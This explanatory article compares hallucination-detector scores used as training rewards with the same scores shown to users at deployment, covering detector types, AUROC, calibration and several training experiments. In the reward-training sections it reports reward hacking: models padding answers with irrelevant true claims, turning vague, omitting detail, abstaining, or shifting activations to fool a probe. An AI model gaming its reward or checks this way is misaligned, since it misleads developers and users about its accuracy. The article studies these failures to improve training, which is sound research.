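# Hallucination Detector Scores as Training Signals and as Deployment-Time Signals in Language Models

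## What a detector's score measures and the two ways to use it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to prompts. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are correct, and its false statements are usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

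A hallucination detector is any procedure that takes a claim, or a whole answer, and returns a score for how likely it is to be a hallucination. Developers can use this score as a training signal to help change the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), in the hope that later answers contain fewer hallucinations. They can also use it as a deployment-time signal, applying it to the finished model's answers without changing the weights, for example to show users a warning beside a doubtful sentence. A developer can use the same detector for both, but whether that is wise depends on how training affects the model's accuracy and the score itself.

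### False claims and unsupported claims

Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out that a researcher on summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true. They propose stating for each task which reference to judge claims against, and calling a claim a hallucination if it is false relative to that reference.

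A hallucination is a claim that is false or that the supplied source text does not support. For example, "Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023" is a hallucination because Jon Fosse won it. If a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, a summary that says the company exceeded them is also a hallucination, regardless of what other sources report. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls the first kind a failure of factuality and the second a failure of faithfulness. A claim that the summary adds and the article never mentions is also a hallucination, even if it is true, because the article does not support it.

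A detector needs only the article to check the summary, but it needs knowledge of the world to check the Murakami sentence. A detector that does one of these checks well may not do the other well. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict with a probability instead of text. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on hallucinated and on clean answers) was 82.5% for conflicts with a supplied source and 75.0% for contradictions of real-world facts. The two figures come from different datasets, so the kind of error may not explain the whole gap.

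### Four kinds of detector

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is a claim checker in which a language model first extracts the checkable claims from an answer, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a model reads up to ten results and judges whether they support the claim. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported, so 15 supported claims out of 20 give 0.75. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), checking an average answer of 14 sentences takes about 60 model or search calls and 100 seconds. When human annotators judged 320 claims against the search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into a single "unsupported" label, so a claim with that label may still be true but lack adequate support in the search results.

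Other detectors need no search engine. One family samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how far they agree, on the theory that a model with a firm basis for an answer will keep giving it, while invented details vary. Semantic entropy is the best-known such measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes how a second model groups the sampled answers by meaning. The entropy is then −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of answers in group C. If three of five samples name Murakami as the 2023 laureate, one names Fosse and one names somebody else, the entropy is about 0.95 (with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method misses an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time,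 because the entropy is then low.

A probe is a small classifier that computes a hallucination score from a model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers the model produces at every token (a word or piece of a word). Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a stronger model with web search to label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or not, then trained probes to predict those labels. Their simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and it adds very little computation. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, it separated hallucinated from supported items better than semantic entropy did, with an AUROC (explained below) of 0.87 against 0.71. But a probe can only learn what its labels contain, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling pipeline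 caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items. Labels on names and dates also give little help in detecting a false sentence in which every entity is real and only the relation between them is wrong.

The last method, which takes the least compute, is to prompt the model to judge its own answer, either with a probability or on a coarse scale. One version that Bouchard and Chauhan describe turns "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct" into 0, 0.5 and 1. The hallucination score is one minus this confidence. How well the method works seems to depend heavily on the setting. Bouchard and Chauhan found that agreement among samples and the probabilities the model assigned to its own words both did better than a language model acting as judge. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested much smaller models and found self-evaluation the best of six methods, though its AUROC was only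 0.69. No ranking of the four kinds of method holds everywhere, so a developer has to test them on the task at hand.

### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

The usual measures of a detector's quality are easiest to understand with a small example. The ten claims below form an invented answer about Murakami, and their scores are also invented.

| Claim about Haruki Murakami | Score | Hallucination? |
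|---|---|---|
| He won the Franz Kafka Prize in 1998 | 0.95 | yes |
| *Kafka on the Shore* appeared in 1992 | 0.90 | yes |
| He ran a jazz bar in Tokyo | 0.85 | no |
| He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023 | 0.80 | yes |
| He translated Raymond Carver into Japanese | 0.70 | no |
| He received the Jerusalem Prize in 2009 | 0.60 | no |
| He studied at the University of Tokyo | 0.55 | yes |
| He was born in 1949 | 0.40 | no |
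| *Norwegian Wood* appeared in 1987 | 0.30 | no |
| He is a Japanese novelist | 0.20 | no |

Four of the ten claims are hallucinations, so the base rate is 40%. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks hallucinations above true claims. Pairing each of the four hallucinations with each of the six true claims gives 24 pairs. The hallucination has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Three of the other four pairs involve the false claim about the University of Tokyo, which the detector scored too low. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.80 for the best scorer in each of its settings on the claims in long answers.

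To warn users, a developer has to choose a threshold and flag the claims that score above it. A threshold of 0.75 flags four claims, three of which are hallucinations. Precision (the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations) is 75%, and so is recall (the share of hallucinations that are flagged). Lowering the threshold to 0.5 flags all four hallucinations but also three true claims, so precision falls to 57%. The AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

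This is one reason to be careful with a headline AUROC. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on one set of long answers, with a precision of 0.89, but its recall was only 0.57, so it missed 43% of the hallucinations. Balanced accuracy can hide just as much. In the tests of jev and its rivals, two detectors tied at a balanced accuracy of about 82.7% on conflicts with a source document. One missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the clean answers, while the other missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%.

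Calibration is another separate property. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, whose forecasts of a 70% chance of rain should be followed by rain about 70% of the time. Likewise, about 70% of the claims that a hallucination detector scores at 0.7 should be hallucinations. The detector in the table fails this test. Its three middle scores, from 0.55 to 0.70, average 0.62, but only one of the three claims is a hallucination. Over all ten claims, the average score is 0.625 and the base rate is 0.40, so the detector overstates the risk of hallucination. Researchers often summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error. They sort the claims into bands by score, measure the gap between the average score and the true share of hallucinations in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by band size. With the top four, middle three and bottom three claims as bands, the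 error is 0.225, which is poor.

A detector can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If we replace every score *s* in the table with 0.9 + *s*/10, the order and the AUROC of 0.83 stay the same, but "he is a Japanese novelist" now gets a hallucination probability of 0.92. Conversely, a detector that gave all ten claims a score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated on this answer but useless for telling the claims apart.

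Real detectors show the same independence. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies temperature scaling, which divides a detector's raw outputs by a constant (here 1.69) before converting them to probabilities. This changes the probabilities but cannot change the detector's accuracy. In Cherif's benchmark, semantic entropy had the best calibration of the six methods, with an error of 0.083, but only after a correction, because its raw hallucination scores were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Detectors can also be well calibrated. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.04 for activation-based detectors on four models, three of them medical.

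Poor calibration is perhaps the lesser defect in a training signal, because a reward that only ranks better answers above worse ones already pushes the model in the right direction. It matters a great deal when users see the score. Developers can often repair calibration afterwards with some labelled claims, but the repair holds only as long as the model keeps producing claims like the ones they used.

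### One false sentence in training

A developer can first use a score, such as the 0.80 for the sentence about Murakami's Nobel Prize, in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A hallucination detector can supply the reward instead of that second model.

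If the reward is one minus the score, the Murakami answer gets a reward of 0.20, and another sample, which names Fosse and has a score of 0.10, gets 0.90. The update shifts probability from the first answer towards the second. After many such updates on thousands of prompts, the model may name Fosse when asked about the 2023 prize, say that it does not know, or write about Murakami's novels without mentioning prizes. Any of these can raise the reward. The reward contains no information about who won, and it can only favour answers that the model already produces some of the time. A user who asks the question after training sees the new answer but no score.

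Reinforcement learning is one way of fine-tuning, which means further training a model after its main training. Other fine-tuning uses no reward, only a loss, which is a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the text its developers want. Training reduces this number. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) uses a detector in this kind of fine-tuning. It adds the detector's prediction error to the language model's loss, so training to reduce that error also changes the weights of the model that writes the answers.

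Training a model hard to improve one number can make it worse at anything the number doesn't measure. To limit the damage, developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise the average of reward − β × KL. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The same kind of penalty can be added to a loss. Obeso and colleagues did this for a variant of their probe that also adjusts the language model, and kept the divergence down to 0.0046 while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.89.

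The penalty restrains the model but doesn't specify what the developers wanted, so it leaves room for reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Each kind of detector can be exploited differently. If the reward comes from a claim checker, a model can collect it by making trivial claims that any search will confirm. If it comes from agreement among samples, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores as well as one that always gives the right answer. Stated confidence is even easier to exploit, because the model only has to state more of it. If the reward comes from a probe, training may change the activations until the probe classifies them as truthful even though the model's output is still false.

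The model doesn't have to intend any of this, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Ordinary rewards already have this problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that a reward which favours length and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrication. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that guessing can only help on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Experiments that use claim checkers and probes as sources of reward have begun to show how often hallucination scores fail in the same way.

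### The same sentence at deployment

The score can also be used without changing the model's weights. If the model writes that Murakami won the prize and the detector returns 0.80, the sentence stays the same and only its display changes. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this with a detector that scores every token. Tokens whose scores exceed a threshold are kept, neighbouring ones are joined into spans, and the spans are mapped back onto the text, where a deeper colour can stand for a higher score. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, yellow highlights mark doubtful tokens in a legal answer, and scores below 0.4 are not shown.

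The user sees the false sentence and the warning together, and has to decide what to do about them. Only user studies can show whether people check the flagged sentence, distrust the whole answer or ignore the colour. Displaying the warning does not change the model's weights, so the false sentence is just as probable the next time someone asks the same question. Because the weights stay fixed, the model also cannot learn to exploit the detector, as it could if it were trained on the score. The detector will keep missing the kinds of errors it misses now, but the display will not increase their share.

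### Borderline uses

Some uses of a score look like one thing and belong with the other. The test is whether the score changes the weights.

Using a detector's score to filter training data makes the score a training signal. Suppose a developer scores a million candidate answers, discards those above 0.5, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The score affects the model's weights by determining which examples the loss is computed on, even though it doesn't appear in a reward or in the loss formula.

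Best-of-n sampling uses the score at deployment. The system samples n answers, say sixteen, and returns the one with the lowest hallucination score. The model's weights do not change, and the user sees only the returned answer, not its score or the other fifteen answers. This procedure carries some of the risk of reward hacking, because the answer with the lowest score may be good or may be a false one that the detector misses, and a larger n gives more chances of both. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, the score also becomes a training signal.

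Blocking also happens at deployment. Obeso and colleagues tested it on short factual questions by stopping the model as soon as any token's score passed a threshold and returning an abstention such as "I don't know". Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The user sees the abstention but not the score. The abstention reads just like one that a model has learned in training, but blocking leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer can undo the whole effect by moving the threshold.

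## Fact-checking scores as rewards for long answers

When a model solves an arithmetic problem, a program can give it a reward of 1 if the final number matches the known solution. A biography may contain thirty claims, and many different biographies of the same person would be equally correct, so there is no single solution to match. A claim checker such as VERISCORE can avoid this problem by comparing the biography with search results instead of a reference answer.

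### From a claim count to a reward

For each answer the model samples during training, the checker extracts the claims, searches for evidence, and counts the total claims (T) and the supported claims (S). The simplest reward from these counts is factual precision, S/T. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, so an answer becomes more probable only if its reward is above that average.

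Developers had trained on similar scores before. Some rewarded summaries that an entailment classifier (a model that predicts whether one text implies another) rated as consistent with the source. Others used FActScore, an older claim checker, to rank a fixed collection of answers. A fixed collection becomes less useful during training because the model's answers stop resembling those in it.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, an early version of which appeared in 2025, ran the checker on fresh answers throughout training. Most of them work at Meta. They had reasons to distrust plain precision as a reward. An answer with one correct claim has a precision of 1, and so does a detailed answer with fifty correct claims, which is much harder to write. Rewarding detail as well doesn't solve the problem, because a model could then recite the same accurate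 Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Their reward therefore has three terms:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third term rewards relevance, where W is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1.

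Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which eight are supported. The first term is 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the term rises to 18/21, or 0.86. If the model instead deletes the two false claims, the term rises to 8/9, or 0.89. Deletion raises the term slightly more here, but it only works if something in the model distinguishes the two false claims from the eight true ones. Padding doesn't require this distinction, because any safe statement will do. Adding sixteen irrelevant claims would raise the term as much as the two deletions, and adding a seventeenth would raise it further.

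The relevance term reduces this incentive but does not remove it. In their main model, μ is 0.1 and λ is 0. If the judge preferred the original answer to the reference but did not prefer the padded answer to it, the original would total 0.83 and the padded answer 0.86, so padding would still increase the reward.

This problem appeared in early experiments, when the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The response was detailed and had high factual precision, but it hardly answered the question.

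### Padding, vagueness and saying less

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the same model with different versions of the reward to see what each term contributes. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They sampled ten answers from it for each of about 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 4,000 other prompts, sampling four answers to each. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of long answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o, a stronger model, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

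| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
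| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest factual precision in the table and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. This is reward hacking, and a developer who judged by factual precision alone would have picked this model. Adding the relevance term to the precision-only reward lowered factual precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. When detail was weighted heavily, the win rate fell below 50% again despite the relevance term.

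The same experiments included a model trained on a fixed set of answer pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Its precision, 67.8%, was nearly the same as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Reinforcement learning on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so the relevance term probably accounts for most of the main model's advantage over DPO, and scoring fresh answers accounts for a smaller part.

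Precision can also rise because the model says less. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B at Baidu with a reward based on a small truthfulness model, which scores each claim without a search. When this was the only factual score in the reward, the model's FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%. But recall, which here compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, fell from 0.66 to 0.37 on one benchmark. On the hardest benchmark, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 15.3% of the time. When the researchers also rewarded the model for covering a checklist of verified facts, recall was 0.68, the win rate was 65.5%, and the FActScore was 61.2%.

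One detector score led to padding and another to omission. The formulas may explain part of the difference. An answer with a single true claim earns only 0.5 under S/(T + 1), but the maximum under an average truthfulness score. In both cases, the developers needed a second score to stop the model from exploiting the first.

A more accurate checker would not necessarily help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a related reward at Scale AI. Each medical or scientific prompt has a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model checks which criteria the answer meets. With a weak checker, the medical model increasingly learned to satisfy the checker instead of the criteria. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end.

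That share stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong checker, which agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. The answers still got worse. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A claim checker penalises false claims, so it should do better on factual correctness, but like the rubric it does little to discourage irrelevant or long-winded text.

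### One mark for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes partial credit with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A language model checks the whole answer for contradictions with relevant passages from web pages. The reward is 0 if the model finds any and 1 otherwise. In the example with ten claims, the original answer earns 0 if the passages contradict at least one of the two false claims. It still earns 0 after ten irrelevant additions, and earns 1 only when the false claims are gone.

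Their main objection to a continuous score is that the model can increase it without fixing any error. In their runs with VERISCORE as the reward, the model learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to replace informative details with trivially true generalities. Vagueness is a natural response to a claim checker, because a precise date is easy to get wrong, and even a correct one gets no credit if the search fails to find it. Almost any search will confirm a general statement, such as that a novelist wrote novels.

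Looking for contradictions also changes which failures the reward penalizes. VERISCORE counts a claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing about it. The binary reward lets such a claim pass, whether it is a true detail that is hard to find or an invented one that the web pages don't address. To make contradictions easier to find, the researchers stored up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance and dropped prompts for which they found fewer than three.

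They compared rewards on two Qwen3 models. For long answers, they report the hallucination rate, the share of claims that the evidence does not support.

| Model and reward | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucination | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| VERISCORE reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |
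| Qwen3-4B before training | 81.9% | 50.5% | 41.7 |
| VERISCORE reward | 61.1% | 32.6% | 38.4 |
| Binary reward | 46.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |

On the 8B model, the two rewards did equally well on WildHallucination, and the binary reward's lead in factuality came from the biographies. The rewards differed more clearly in general answer quality, which a language model judges on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The model trained on VERISCORE lost 12.5 points, while the one trained on the binary reward lost less than one. On the 4B model, the binary reward led on both factuality benchmarks and the gap in quality was smaller.

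The biographies became much shorter, with the average number of claims falling from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The binary reward also gives 1 to an answer of "I don't know", and the 8B model learned to answer this way on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about mostly obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the researchers required a best guess, the model's accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

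No one has shown that the binary reward beats the full reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used in the Meta experiments. The VERISCORE reward it was compared with seems to have been only the share of supported claims, without the relevance term that raised the win rate in those experiments. The loss of quality on AlpacaEval resembles what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they left that term out.

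A model can also exploit the binary reward, raising its average score by writing less. If each claim in an answer has an independent 10% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims is free of errors about 35% of the time, and one with thirty claims only about 4% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, answers became so short that general quality suffered. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, a rule that protects quality under any reward.

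Turning a score into 0 or 1 is not enough by itself to maintain answer quality, which still fell when every answer with a VERISCORE above 0.5 received a reward of 1. When the reward was the share of claims that no passage contradicted, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. Only rewarding the whole answer when no passage contradicted any part of it avoided both problems, and this also required the drift penalty.

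### An independent test of five methods

The teams that designed the methods reported nearly all of these gains themselves. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) is the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual. It rebuilds each method in its original setting, then compares all five on the same model and benchmarks.

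One of the five is the Meta reward. Another, FLAME, fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions and then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by factual precision. FactAlign labels both whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undisirable, and trains the model to produce more of the desirable ones. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, mainly reward short answers and abstentions.

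Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any method in its original setting. When they retrained FLAME on a 70-billion-parameter model, it reached a FActScore of 54.2 on biographies, better than the published 47.9. But they did not reproduce FLAME's claim that it improves factuality without reducing helpfulness. Judges preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. The researchers had to replace the unreleased reward models and could not isolate the cause of the difference.

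They tested FactAlign's released model and found an improvement of 2.7 points on a combined measure of precision and recall. When they trained a smaller model themselves, it lost 2.6 points, but they left out the general training data that the original had mixed in. The FactAlign paper also reported a small loss without that data, so at least part of FactAlign's gain seems to come from the data mixture and not from the fact-checking score.

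For the common benchmark, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They used VERISCORE to score 490 biographies and 248 answers to general factual instructions (Alpaca-Fact), and added two sets of short questions. They also had a language model remove claims irrelevant to the prompt, then recomputed precision without counting those claims as supported.

| Model | Precision, biographies | After relevance filter | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | After relevance filter |
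|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| Meta reward | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

None of these differences from the untrained model was statistically significant. Across all the measures and all five methods, only two gains were significant. One was FAITH's, whose biographies had shrunk to about three words and averaged 0.4 supported claims. The other was a gain of 0.017 for the Meta reward on biographies, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines filtered precision and recall. This gain disappeared when the researchers raised the number of claims needed for full recall from 20 to 23.

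The model trained with the Meta reward also did worse on short questions. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the untrained model declined 81% of the questions and the trained one only 41%. The trained model got a few more right (5.2% instead of 3.4%), but accuracy on attempted questions fell from 18.1% to 8.9%. Most of these changes had already happened during supervised fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning, so it is not clear that the fact-checking reward caused them.

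Amatya and colleagues argue that the methods reward things other than factuality. Claims that are true but irrelevant count as supported, and they found such filler in 36% of the biographies from the model trained on the Meta reward. In a run without the relevance term, a model asked about the life of the garden designer Diego Suarez said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer earned 0.93 on the first term of the reward. When they included the relevance term, it contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

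The figure of 36% shows less than it may seem to. It is the lowest among the methods that write long answers, which range from 36% to 46%. The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for those methods, but it also lowered the untrained model's by about 7 points on biographies and 13 on Alpaca-Fact, so most of the filler was evidently there before any of this training. The evidence on the Meta reward is mixed. Of these methods, it had the smallest drop in precision on biographies (4 points) and the largest on Alpaca-Fact (15 points), where its precision ended up slightly below the untrained model's. The reproduction shows convincingly that filler raises the reward, but it doesn't clearly show that training on the reward produced more filler.

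The filter removes too many claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the model that judged relevance was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper limits. VERISCORE had a similar bias. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, so using it as a training reward will penalize many claims that a person would consider supported.

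The choice of evidence affected the results more than the choice of method. When the researchers checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking changed, with the model trained on the Meta reward now doing significantly better than the untrained one. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be due to the search engine.

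The main limit of the reproduction is the amount of training. The run with the Meta reward took 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72 during the first such run, so the model had hardly begun to learn from the reward, let alone exploit it. In the original setting, this short run added 1.1 points of precision on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 from the full-length training. The researchers trained each method only once, on a single 8B model for the common comparison, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

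The published gain of 23 points may well be real. Chen, Asai and colleagues also found large reductions in hallucination when they used VERISCORE to train other models, though quality fell. The reproduction did not find the gain in a short, inexpensive run, and nobody outside the original team has confirmed it for the full reward. Every large gain reported here was also measured with automatic checkers similar to the ones used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this problem by using different models for training and evaluation, but they did no human evaluation because they considered it too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer.

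### What a check costs

A claim checker takes a lot of time and computation for a reward. Li and colleagues found that VERISCORE used an average of 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens per answer. Checking an answer took 235 seconds when the steps ran one after another and 11 seconds when they ran in parallel. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under 5 seconds, but their checker needed 32 high-end graphics processors in addition to the 40 that ran and trained the model.

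Their reinforcement learning run made one pass through about 4,000 prompts with four answers to each, producing about 16,000 answers that no user reads. At the rates Li and colleagues measured, checking them would take roughly 530,000 searches and 5.4 billion tokens. If the developer changes the reward and trains again, or moves to a new model, the checker has to score a new set of answers.

At deployment, the checker scores one answer per question instead of four, but the total amount of checking grows with the number of users. A service that answered 16,000 questions a day and checked every answer in the same way would do as much checking each day as the whole training run. For a popular service, training on the score therefore requires far less checking than displaying it on every answer. A specialised tool with a few hundred questions a day could take weeks or months to do as much checking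 as one training run.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every sampled answer, but at deployment a developer can also run the checker selectively, either when a user asks for it or only on sentences that a cheaper detector has flagged. The user may wait several seconds for the result, but the rest of the answer can already be on the screen. In training, a slow checker delays the next update and leaves expensive hardware idle.

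Developers have therefore looked for rewards that require less computation. The binary reward scores answers two to four times as fast as VERISCORE because it processes the whole answer once instead of verifying each claim. Li and colleagues did the searches before training. They sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and used the results to build the checklists and train the truthfulness model. This preparation took 20 hours, but scoring an answer then took about 2 seconds and required no searches. Computing the rewards for one training step took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 seconds using FActScore. Probes may require even less computation.

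The saving brings a new weakness because the truthfulness model, unlike a search, cannot find evidence about claims that nobody anticipated. It can only generalise from claims that the starting model made before training. As training changes what the language model writes, more of its claims will fall outside that set, and the reward for them will depend on how well a small classifier generalises to them.

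## Rewards for abstention, consistency and stated confidence

A short factual question usually has one right answer, so a program can check the model's reply against a stored answer with very little compute. This lets developers reward how the model behaves when it has not learned the answer, which a claim checker handles badly. Some developers reward the model for declining to answer. Others reward it for giving the same answer every time, on the theory that it has probably learned an answer it gives consistently, or for stating an accurate probability that its answer is right.

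### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues blame bluffing partly on tests that reward guessing, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". They propose keeping 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, but deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

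The same argument applies to rewards in training. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) gave a model +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which exceeds the reward for declining only when p is above 2/3. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards gives +1, 0 and −2, which is the scheme of Kalai and colleagues with t = 2/3.

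The full KnowRL reward also includes a point for correct formatting and the share of factual statements in the model's reasoning that a checker can verify. According to Amatya and colleagues, this share counts only when the final answer is wrong, which lowers the threshold for answering somewhat. If half of the statements pass the check, a wrong answer earns −0.5 instead of −1, and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 0.6.

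Training builds the same threshold into the model for every user. Somebody stuck on a crossword would welcome an answer with a 40% chance of being right, while a pharmacist checking a dose would want a warning about one with an 80% chance. A model with a two-thirds threshold withholds the answer from the crossword solver and gives the pharmacist an answer without a warning. If the developer displays a score instead, both users see the answer and can apply their own thresholds. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt as a compromise. A single model could then be the best at every threshold, whereas with an unstated threshold no model suits everyone unless it is always right.

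Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and the share of questions it declined rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. These percentages imply that the model got five questions right before training and five afterwards. Training turned 61 wrong answers into abstentions, which helps users who would have believed those answers. But the model still got fewer than 3% of its attempts right, so it would have earned more reward by declining nearly every question.

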